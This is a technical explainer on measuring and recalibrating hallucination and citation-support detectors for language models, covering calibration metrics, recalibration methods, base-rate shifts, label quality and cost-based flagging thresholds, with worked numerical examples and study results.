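The likelihood gap is not a probability, since it can be negative or greater than 1, and its size doesn't show what share of sentences with that gap are supported. The probability of the text itself doesn't measure whether the text is correct either. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for a lunch recipe, which might write one for tomato soup or quinoa salad. Either text can be improbable because there are so many other recipes, even if it contains no errors.

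### Measuring calibration

Let *p* be a detector's stated chance that a claim is unsupported. The detector is calibrated if, for every value of *p*,

P(unsupported | stated chance = *p*) = *p*

Many researchers instead measure the calibration of confidence, which is the stated probability that the detector's decision is right. With a threshold of 0.5, confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

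A reliability diagram groups decisions into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the detector is calibrated and below it if the detector is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many decisions each bin contains.

The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the distance from the diagonal in each bin and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its size:

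ECE = Σ over bins (decisions in bin / all decisions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector makes 100 decisions at confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The distances between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All of this error comes from the decisions at confidence 0.9, which a reader would trust most and which are overconfident by 20 points.

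The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the first group adds 70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9² = 25 and the second adds 60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6² = 24, so the Brier score is 49/200 = 0.245. Changing the 0.9s to 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.225, because the detector would still be poor at separating its right decisions from its wrong ones. Stating 0.65 for all 200 decisions would give 0.2275, which is almost as good.

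The calibration slope shows whether probabilities are too extreme. It uses log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated probabilities:

log-odds(observed) = *k* + *m* × log-odds(stated)

A slope *m* below 1 indicates overconfidence. If *m* is 0.5 and *k* is 0, a stated probability of 0.9 corresponds to a real frequency of 0.75, and a stated probability of 0.1 corresponds to 0.25.

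The ECE is the most common of these measures, but it can be too high or too low. Small bins inflate it because the share of correct decisions in each bin varies by chance. In a bin of 20 decisions at confidence 0.9, that share will differ from 90% by about 5 percentage points on average, even with perfect calibration. Errors within a bin can also cancel, which lowers the ECE. Suppose a detector flags 100 claims and accepts 100 others, all at confidence 0.9, and 80 of the flags and all 100 acceptances are right. Then 90% of the decisions are right, so the ECE for confidence is zero, although only 80% of the flags are right. Binning by *p* separates flags from acceptances and gives an ECE of 0.10.

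### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration fits a function that converts the verifier's raw scores into probabilities, without changing the verifier. The function must be fitted on a calibration set of labelled claims that the verifier did not see in training. In the formulas below, *z* is the log-odds of 1 − *s*, the raw probability that a claim is unsupported, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

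**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one positive number, the temperature *T*:

*p* = σ(*z* / *T*)

If a claim has a support score of 0.8, the raw probability that it is unsupported is 0.2. With a temperature of *T* = 2, this becomes 0.33. The usual way to choose *T* is to minimise the log loss on the calibration set, which takes few labels because *T* is a single number. On a task with 100 image classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it was the best method overall on their image data.

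Temperature scaling suits hallucination flags less well. It divides the log-odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so a raw probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. With 100 classes, a high temperature can bring the top class down towards 1%, but with two classes the top class can't go below 50%. Suppose the detector from the earlier example, whose flags were right only 32% of the time, flags a claim when the raw probability is above 0.5. At any temperature, it would still assign every flagged claim a probability above 0.5.

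*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If every confidence is above one half and the accuracy is below one half, the ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. Shen tested small models that answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a confidence for each answer. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its ECE after scaling had to exceed 0.276, and it was 0.283 at the best temperature.

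**Platt scaling** adds a shift *k* to the formula and fits both numbers by logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*m* × *z* + *k*)

The shift lets probabilities cross 0.5. With *m* = 0.5 and *k* = −1, a support score of 0.8 gives a 16% chance that the claim is unsupported. Platt scaling also works when the input *z* doesn't come from a probability, such as a likelihood gap (with its sign reversed, because a low gap suggests an unsupported claim). Fitting two numbers still takes little data, but the limit is how many examples of the rarer class there are. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a calibration set of 200 contains only about ten of them. The method also assumes a smooth S-shaped relation between score and risk, so it fits badly if, for example, the risk is flat over most of the range and then jumps.

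The table compares ECEs from two studies. Shen used 200 calibration questions per task and measured ECE on held-out questions. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 calibration examples for each method and measured ECE on emotion labels. None of these tasks involves attribution.

| Model and task | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
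|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Gemma3-1B, science questions | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science questions | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, emotion labels | 0.819 | 0.391 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Temperature scaling did as well as the other methods for Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 75% of its questions correctly, but failed for the two models that were usually wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which adjusts how confident a model's wording sounds, also reports that Platt scaling beat temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning.

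**Histogram binning** makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and probability. It divides the raw scores into bins and assigns each claim the fraction of calibration claims in its bin that were unsupported. If 8 of the 100 calibration claims with raw scores between 0.2 and 0.3 were unsupported, a new claim in that range gets 0.08. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.027, and ten bins of 100 claims each need 1,000 labels. Verifier scores often cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves the middle bins nearly empty unless the operator sets the boundaries to equalise the counts. A sparse bin can get a lower probability than the bin below it. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, binning raised the ECE from 4.9% to 6.5%.

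**Isotonic regression** chooses the bins from the data by fitting the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. For example, suppose six claims, sorted from lowest to highest raw risk, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means unsupported. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The probabilities of 0 and 1 imply complete certainty, but each is based on only two claims. Because the method is so flexible, it needs more data. Histogram binning is a special case of isotonic regression, yet Guo and colleagues found that isotonic regression usually calibrated worse.

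In Shen's tests, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had similar ECEs, but isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one. An operator can't place a threshold between claims that share a probability, so a method with a slightly better ECE can leave fewer usable thresholds.

### What recalibration cannot improve

A strictly increasing function *g*, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling with a positive *m*, preserves the order of the claims' stated risks. The AUC depends only on this order, so it stays the same. Flagging every claim with *p* ≥ *t* flags the same claims as *g*(*p*) ≥ *g*(*t*), so the same pairs of catch rate and false-flag rate are available before and after applying *g*. Accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 can still change, because *g* can move claims across it.

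If Platt scaling fits a negative *m*, it reverses the ranking, and an AUC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. Three of the six methods that Cherif tested gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones, so Cherif had to reverse their scores before comparing the methods.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, and the detector catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 others. The table compares three ways of stating probabilities for these sentences, with the ECE computed on *p*.

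| Stated chance of being unsupported | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every sentence | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| 1 if flagged, 0 if not | 0.10 | 0.1000 | 0.90 |
| 0.321 if flagged, 0.006 if not | 0 | 0.0355 | 0.90 |

The constant forecast matches the base rate, so its ECE is zero, but any threshold on it flags every sentence or none. Treating flags as certainties gives a Brier score twice as bad as the constant's, even though the flags are informative. Only the recalibrated flags do well on all three measures. The constant's Brier score of 0.0475 looks excellent because unsupported sentences are rare, so a Brier score is meaningful only when compared with the constant forecast's score on the same data.

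Something close to this happens in practice. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of Shen's science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.509. In Cherif's comparison, the best-calibrated method, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUC of 0.527. A method based on agreement between repeated answers had a much worse ECE (0.372) but a better AUC (0.638). The agreement method is the better starting point because recalibration can fix a poor ECE but not a poor ranking.

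### How well calibrated detectors are

In 2024, Valentin and colleagues built a hallucination detection pipeline that computes a score, calibrates it and then applies a threshold. In one test, they used FEVER, a set of claims with source documents, and left out the claims for which the documents gave too little information. Calibration improved an entailment model's Brier score from 0.249 to 0.167. Without calibration, the score was barely better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. But calibration slightly worsened the Brier score of a language-model judge that looked for contradictions between the claim and the source, from 0.058 to 0.063.

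Most operators should expect less favourable results than these. Valentin and colleagues used 80% of the data for calibration and fitted corrections for overlapping groups of similar texts. Corrections that differ between groups can change the ranking, so some of the entailment model's improvement may have come from information about the topic.

Logistic regression can also combine several scores, using their log-odds as inputs. On FEVER, this gave a Brier score of 0.054, better than any single score, calibrated or not. To limit the number of model calls, the program tries every subset of scores that stays within a set limit and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. A limit of three calls was enough to match the full combination on FEVER.

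Some newer judges return probabilities as their main output. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each without writing any text. For comparison, they asked gpt-6-sol, a general OpenAI model, for a verdict and its own probability estimates. The test used 9,852 samples from six data sets, covering five types of hallucination.

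Most of these samples don't test attribution, because only those for context inconsistency, 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, come with source material to check against. For the other types of hallucination, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, compare parts of the answer with each other, or check the answer against the user's instructions.

All six judges were overconfident on average. Four decision models (jev, d1, clef and pplx) had ECEs between 0.083 and 0.136, and their average confidence was 4 to 12 percentage points above their accuracy. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, had an ECE of 0.187 and was 18 points overconfident, and gpt-6-sol had an ECE of 0.157 and was 16 points overconfident. The median calibration slope of gpt-6-sol was 0.36, so with an intercept of zero, a stated probability of 0.9 would correspond to an actual probability of about 0.69.

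High confidence did not reliably indicate a correct decision. gpt-6-sol gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of at least 0.9, and these included 69% of its errors. For gpt-6-luna, the figures were 65% and 47%, and only 77% of its high-confidence decisions were right. The other decision models made 10 to 30% of their errors at this level. A human who reviewed only the decisions below 0.9 would therefore miss most of gpt-6-sol's errors.

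The next table gives averages over the five decision models. The last column is the probability that a correct decision has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Hallucination type | ECE | Overconfidence | Correct above incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.093 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Factual contradiction | 0.103 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Factual fabrication | 0.134 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.136 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
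| Instruction inconsistency | 0.145 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Context inconsistency, the type closest to attribution, has the lowest ECE. But this result comes from only one data set, and differences between data sets explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, compared with 15% for differences between models. The ECE is also an average, and gpt-6-luna did much worse. On RAGTruth, it was 31 points overconfident and flagged 70% of the answers that contained no hallucination. Its accuracy was below 50% at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

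Liu and colleagues also used confidence to decide when to use a second model. For context inconsistency, they sent the 20% of pplx's answers with the lowest confidence to jev, which raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, or to 84.2% when they chose the share on separate data. This only requires ranking pplx's answers by confidence, so it works without calibration.

### When the base rate changes

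All of these probabilities depend on the mix of claims in the test. Hallucinations made up 35% of the RAGTruth answers and 70% of the instruction-following samples in Liu and colleagues' data. In Cherif's data, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 93% across three sets of questions. The rate may be very different where a detector is actually used.

A simple correction exists if the scores of unsupported claims keep the same distribution, and so do the scores of supported claims, while the proportions of the two change. Write *f*(*s* | unsupported) and *f*(*s* | supported) for these distributions and *b* for the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a claim with score *s* is unsupported:

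*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*f*(*s* | unsupported) / *f*(*s* | supported)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

When the base rate moves from *b* to *b*′, only the last factor changes. Dividing the new equation by the old one removes the distributions:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Suppose an operator fitted the probabilities on balanced data, but 5% of claims are unsupported in use. The old base-rate odds are 1 and the new ones are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A stated probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/19, so the corrected probability is 0.05. This equals the new base rate because a stated 0.5 on balanced data means that the score is equally common among supported and unsupported claims, and so is no evidence either way. A stated 0.9 becomes 0.32, and a stated 0.95 becomes 0.5.

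The correction subtracts the same amount from every claim's log-odds, here log 19 or 2.94, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Platt scaling can make this correction by changing the shift *k*, but temperature scaling can't.

Detectors with similar balanced accuracy can differ widely in how often their flags are right. On RAGTruth, pplx and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7% at the default threshold of 0.5. But pplx caught 68.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while gpt-6-sol caught 94.1% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. At RAGTruth's base rate, these figures imply that 92% of pplx's flags and 64% of gpt-6-sol's are right. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated and the catch and false-flag rates stayed the same, those shares would fall to 53% and 15%.

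The correction needs the new base rate, and the share of claims that the detector flags is not a substitute for it. Labelling a random sample is the direct way to find it. Under the same assumption of fixed distributions, an operator can also work backwards from the flag rate *r*, the catch rate *c* and the false-flag rate *f*:

*b*′ = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

The example detector flags 14% of sentences, catches 90% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the estimated base rate of unsupported sentences is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. When unsupported sentences are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If that rate were really 12%, the estimate would fall to 2.6%.

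The assumption of fixed distributions is also doubtful when improvements to the system lower the base rate. Liu and colleagues found that pplx detected 96% of RAGTruth answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. Its balanced accuracy was 85% on answers from Llama-2 models and 54% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer who switches to a better model may therefore get fewer unsupported claims, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect. Correcting only for the base rate would miss this increase in difficulty.

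## Checking a score against human labels

AUCs, calibrated probabilities and thresholds all come from comparing a detector's scores with labelled claims, so faulty labels make all of them wrong. A sound check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the system that the detector will monitor, including claims that the detector would accept.
2. Have at least two people label each claim separately for support, then settle their disagreements.
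3. Divide the claims by source document into three parts, for fitting, choosing the threshold and testing.
4. Report the catch rate and the false-flag rate on the test part separately.
5. Compute confidence intervals by resampling whole source documents.

The sample has to include accepted claims because labels on flagged claims alone give the precision but don't show how many unsupported claims were accepted. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. An operator who needs more can label extra low-scoring claims, but must then give them less weight when estimating rates for the whole system.

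### What the labels measure

Labels must measure the same property as the score they are used to check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) provides 900 answers that humans labelled for truth. Annotators compared each answer with reference answers and could consult outside sources if the comparison was inconclusive. When these labels are used to check an attribution score, correctly flagging a true but unsupported statement counts as an error.

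Another problem is that annotators may not label whole texts strictly. Most summary benchmarks have one human label per summary, and by definition a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence, then combined each model's verdicts by taking either the lowest (the strict rule) or the mean. The human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models on two of the four data sets, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to accept many summaries in which most, but not all, sentences are supported.

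Errors by the models could produce the same pattern, because one mistaken verdict changes the minimum more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against 492 hand-labelled sentences and found too few errors to explain it. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged a sentence as unfaithful. An annotator reread up to 25 of these summaries per data set and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as real errors. A verifier that catches such an error is scored as having raised a false alarm, which is a good reason to label each claim separately.

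Checking a score also requires a rule for whether partly supported sentences count as unsupported. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of cited sentences from 45 systems in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. Of 6,742 sentences labelled from scratch, the judges found full support for 2,752, partial support for 1,652 and no support for 2,338. The base rate of unsupported sentences is 35% if only those with no support count, and 59% if partly supported ones are included. *VeriTrail* (2025) puts refuted claims and claims without enough evidence into one class, "not fully supported", which suits a detector meant to flag both.

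People disagree about labels even when the rules are clear. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) searched 1,749 examples from 14 support benchmarks for bad labels. Two annotators read each of the 344 examples in which a language model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that three other model judges accepted. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% in the first round, partly because these were the contested cases. The review found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%).

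In one ambiguous example, the label depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. In others, it depends on rounding, such as whether "1000.3" supports "1000". An operator can group such cases separately and report results with and without them.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine verifiers. But Seo and colleagues only reviewed labels that differed from a language model's verdict, so every correction moved a label towards that verdict. They excluded the four models used to find these labels from the ranking, but other language models with similar tendencies may still have benefited.

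### Splits and confidence intervals

Sentences about the same document share names, wording and evidence. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a trained detector can score well on the test data by recognising the document. Keeping each document on one side of the split, as Bouke did, prevents this.

The threshold needs its own data because a trained detector usually separates its training claims better than new ones, so a threshold chosen on the training claims will be wrong for new ones. The test data must not inform any choice, including the choice of prompt. Goo and colleagues compared two prompts for AttrScore-3B on 208 SciFact pairs, where the first had a Cohen's κ of 0.46 with the human labels and the second 0.33. On 802 different pairs, the first had 0.38 and the second 0.57, so choosing by κ on the 208 pairs would have picked the worse prompt by that measure.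 They had chosen the first prompt because it accepted more of the supported claims, and it still did on the 802 pairs (94% against 87%).

Confidence intervals also have to account for sentences that come from the same document. Bouke's test set from TofuEval has 973 sentences but only 20 meetings, or about 49 sentences per meeting. If the detector's errors within a meeting have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of its error rate is 1 + (48.65 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.4 times what it would be for independent sentences. The 973 sentences therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as 290 independent sentences would.

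A bootstrap by source accounts for this. A program draws 20 meetings at random with replacement, keeps all of their sentences and computes the AUC or error rate. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two detectors, it computes the result for each on the same draw and records the difference. Bouke found that scoring TofuEval sentences by their own gap gave an AUC 0.033 higher than using the gap of the whole answer, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.066. The advantage is probably real but could be tiny.

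### Five verifiers on the same citations

The next table shows the error rates that Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact for five verifiers at their built-in thresholds. Recall is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and specificity, or the catch rate, is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Verifier | Recall on supported claims | Specificity | False-flag rate |
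|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 54% |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 75% |

The sample has 137 supported claims and 71 unsupported ones, so these rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for AttrScore-3B's specificity runs from about 42% to 65%.

These differences help explain why the same verifiers reported unsupported rates from about 3% to about 18% on the literature systems' outputs. A reported rate includes false flags as well as correct ones. If 5% of citations are unsupported, raising the catch rate from 54% to 97% adds about 2 percentage points to the reported rate, while raising the false-flag rate from 2% to 12% adds 9.5. A strict verifier therefore reports a higher rate mainly because it rejects more supported citations.

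Goo and colleagues give this explanation for most of the rise from 3% to 18%. It is probably right, but they had no human labels for these citations to confirm it. In a sample of 300, DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53 citations and AttrScore-3B flagged 13, with nine in common. If all 53 were unsupported, AttrScore-3B would have caught 17% of them, far below its 54% on SciFact.

Much of the difference disappears when the verifiers have comparable thresholds. Goo and colleagues compared the three that give continuous scores, using thresholds that caught the same share of unsupported SciFact claims. The three then required similar amounts of human review. Their AUCs were also similar, but each had a confidence interval about 0.1 wide, so the test could have missed a real difference of a few points.

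Verifiers with similar AUCs can flag different claims. Agreement on flags is twice the number of claims that both verifiers flag, divided by the total number of flags from both. In the sample of 300, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, with five in common, so their agreement was 10/33, or 0.30. Across the three pairs of verifiers, agreement on flags ranged from 0.27 to 0.30, while agreement on supported citations ranged from 0.90 to 0.96.

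The high agreement on supported citations means little, because two verifiers that flagged 13 and 20 of the 300 citations at random would still score about 0.94 by accepting nearly everything. The low agreement on flags has two causes. The first is that some verifiers flag far more citations than others. DeBERTa-NLI flagged four times as many as AttrScore-3B, so their agreement couldn't have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged all 13 of AttrScore-3B's. Changing a threshold could reduce that mismatch. The second is that verifiers disagree about which citations are bad. This mostly explains the agreement of 0.30 between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers and could have reached 0.79. The interval for that 0.30 runs from 0.08 to 0.50 because there are so few flags. Still, the two verifiers flagged five of the same citations, compared with about one expected by chance,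 so they do detect some of the same problems.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found similar disagreement on 14 human-labelled data sets. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, a model in the MiniCheck series, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but on five of the data sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, they had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B accepted about 53% and caught about 68%. That difference matters whenever one kind of error is worse than the other.

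A verifier's verdict also depends on how much of the passage it receives. Goo and colleagues warn that keeping only a fixed opening section of each passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold, because it removes evidence that appears later. For AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI, they used overlapping windows of 600 characters and counted a citation as supported if any window supported it.

Windows can still separate facts that only support a claim when read together. When Godbole and Jia split long documents into chunks for Bespoke-7B, the model labeled claims as supported 6% less often on average. For claims whose wording came from several chunks, splitting changed more than 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 data sets. A validation run should therefore split documents the same way as the working system.

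### Three tests for a dependence score

A dependence score can be useful in three ways, each of which needs its own test. It can predict how a response changes when sources are removed, point a reviewer to a supporting passage, or rank unsupported claims as more suspect.

*ContextCite* uses the linear datamodeling score to test how well attribution scores predict the effect of deleting sources. It deletes random sets of sources other than the sets used to fit the scores. For each deletion, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources to get a predicted effect, and records the actual probability of the response. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted effects and the actual probabilities.

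Suppose three sources have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Four deletions leave sources 1 and 2, source 1 alone, sources 2 and 3, and source 3 alone. Adding the scores of the remaining sources gives predicted effects of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the actual probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, only the last two are in the wrong order, and the Spearman rank correlation is 0.8.

This test needs no human labels, since it checks the scores against the model's own behaviour. In *ContextCite*'s experiments, attention weights did almost as well as the fitted scores for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a method that passes on one model needs testing again on another. The test compares deletions within one response. Doubling every score for that response leaves the correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation doesn't establish that one threshold suits all responses.

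Bouke asked three annotators to judge whether 120 supported sentences were each supported by the chunk whose deletion had lowered the sentence's probability most. The chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%. The annotators agreed closely on whether there was any support, with a Fleiss' κ (agreement beyond chance among several raters) of 0.94. In a separate sample of 556 supported sentences, a language-model judge found at least partial support in 88.1% of the chunks selected by deletion, compared with 16.4% of chunks chosen at random from the same context.

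Both samples contain only supported sentences, so these results don't show how well the method detects unsupported claims. Measuring that requires the labelled claims and error rates described earlier. Even for an unsupported sentence, the method returns the chunk with the largest effect, and a reviewer may mistake that chunk for evidence.

A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. When a model misreads a passage and writes a sentence based on it, an accurate dependence score is high for that passage and correctly predicts the effect of deleting it. But the passage doesn't support the sentence, and a detector that flags low dependence wouldn't flag the sentence.

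BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, can find supporting passages without measuring dependence or running the model that wrote the answer. On 1,375 questions about research papers, Goo and colleagues found that BM25 ranked the human-labelled supporting passage first 69% of the time, compared with 58% for AttrScore-3B and 3% for random choice. BM25 would be a poor detector, though, because passages that refute a claim use much the same words as passages that support it. On SciFact, the average word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones.

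A score can also help detect unsupported sentences without measuring their dependence on the passages. In Bouke's tests on RAGTruth, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model, had an AUC of 0.657. Perplexity is computed from a single run with all the passages in place, so it can't show which passage mattered or what would happen if one were removed.

### Labels made by a language model

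Human labels are slow to collect, so many researchers use labels from a language model instead, as Yan and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.6 when they tested attention scores. The test then measures agreement with that model. A probability calibrated on its labels is the chance that the model would label a claim unsupported, and the model may miss the same errors as the verifier being tested.

In the TREC data, when human judges labelled sentences without seeing GPT-4o's label, GPT-4o gave the same label as the judge for 56% of them, on a scale of full, partial or no support. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18% of these sentences, and the judges chose it for 35%. Agreement was 72% when judges could see GPT-4o's label first. Those judges worked on different topics, which may explain part of the increase, but a suggested label can also sway people. Annotators for a validation set should therefore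 choose their labels before they see any verdict from a model.

Human judges are sometimes wrong when they disagree with a model. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the original human judge had disagreed. Among the sentences that the original judge had labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31% and with neither 18%. Some of the original judges had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on memory. GPT-4o sometimes labelled a sentence as partially supported when it only shared the passage's theme. One person's judgments of disputed sentences aren't enough to establish which labeller is better overall.

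*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also reports that adjudicators usually sided with language models over the original annotators, especially when the models gave detailed reasons and quoted evidence. The models may have been right more often, or their explanations may have persuaded the adjudicators. The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves. Part of the disagreement comes from the texts, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agree with people much less on texts that human annotators also disagree about.

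Human checks are still needed when a second model labels the data. For *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person decided the cases where they differed. That person chose GPT-5-mini's label about 49% of the time, Claude's about 41% and a third label about 10%. Nobody checked the cases where the two models agreed, so any errors they shared stayed in the data. Such errors are plausible because, on the disputed TREC sentences labelled from scratch, Llama-3.1's agreement (κ) was 0.60 with GPT-4o but −0.20 with the original human judges.

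An operator can estimate how much a model's labelling errors distort a verifier's measured catch rate by having people check a random sample of the claims under each label. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 claims as unsupported, and people confirm all 100. They also check 200 of the 900 claims it labelled as supported and find that 10 are unsupported, which implies about 45 in the full 900. A verifier that flags exactly the model's 100 claims appears to have a catch rate of 100%, but its real catch rate is about 100/145, or 69%.

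## Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

A calibrated probability gives the risk that a claim is unsupported. Whether to flag the claim also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A missed error in a drug dose can harm a patient, while a needless flag may take up two minutes of a reviewer's time.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the calibrated chance that a claim is unsupported, *m* the cost of a miss and *r* the cost of a false flag, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *r*. Flagging is cheaper when

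*p* > *r* / (*r* + *m*)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false flag, the operator should flag any claim whose probability *p* of being unsupported is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. This includes a claim that has a 94% chance of being supported. On a calibrated support score, which is 1 − *p*, the threshold τ is about 0.95. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar case from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

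This formula charges nothing for a correct flag. If a person reads every flagged claim, though, the reading costs *r* whether or not the claim turns out to be bad. Suppose the reader always catches the error. Flagging then costs exactly *r*, accepting still costs *p* × *m* on average, and the rule becomes

*p* > *r* / *m*

With *m* = 20*r*, the two formulas give similar cut-offs, 1/21 and 1/20. The gap is wider when the costs are closer together. With *m* = 2*r*, the cut-offs are 1/3 and 1/2. If the reader catches only a share *q* of the errors, the cut-off rises to *r* / (*q* × *m*), because some of the reading is wasted. With *q* = 0.8 and *m* = 20*r*, it is 1/16.

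The two formulas are easy to confuse. Elkan discusses a set of loan applications whose published costs are 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for refusing a bad one. He objects that refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever applied, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost, as both kinds of flag do in the *r*/*m* rule. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, keeps the costs of 5 and 1 with free correct decisions but gives the cut-off as 1/5, whereas Elkan's formula gives 1/6.

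Misses can also differ in how much harm they do, even between claims from the same system. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that a wrong statement about a polyp is potentially harmful, while a misidentified anatomical landmark is less immediately dangerous. An operator who considers missing the first error as bad as 100 false flags, and missing the second as bad as 5, should use cut-offs of 1/101 and 1/6. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues from this kind of calculation that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

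### Overconfident probabilities

The cut-off is only right if *p* is calibrated, and low cut-offs are especially sensitive to overconfidence. If a detector has a calibration slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero, the real log-odds are half the predicted ones, so a claim with a predicted risk of 1% has a real risk of 9%. With *m* = 20*r*, the operator accepts this claim at an expected cost of 1.8*r*, although flagging it would have an expected cost of only 0.9*r*.

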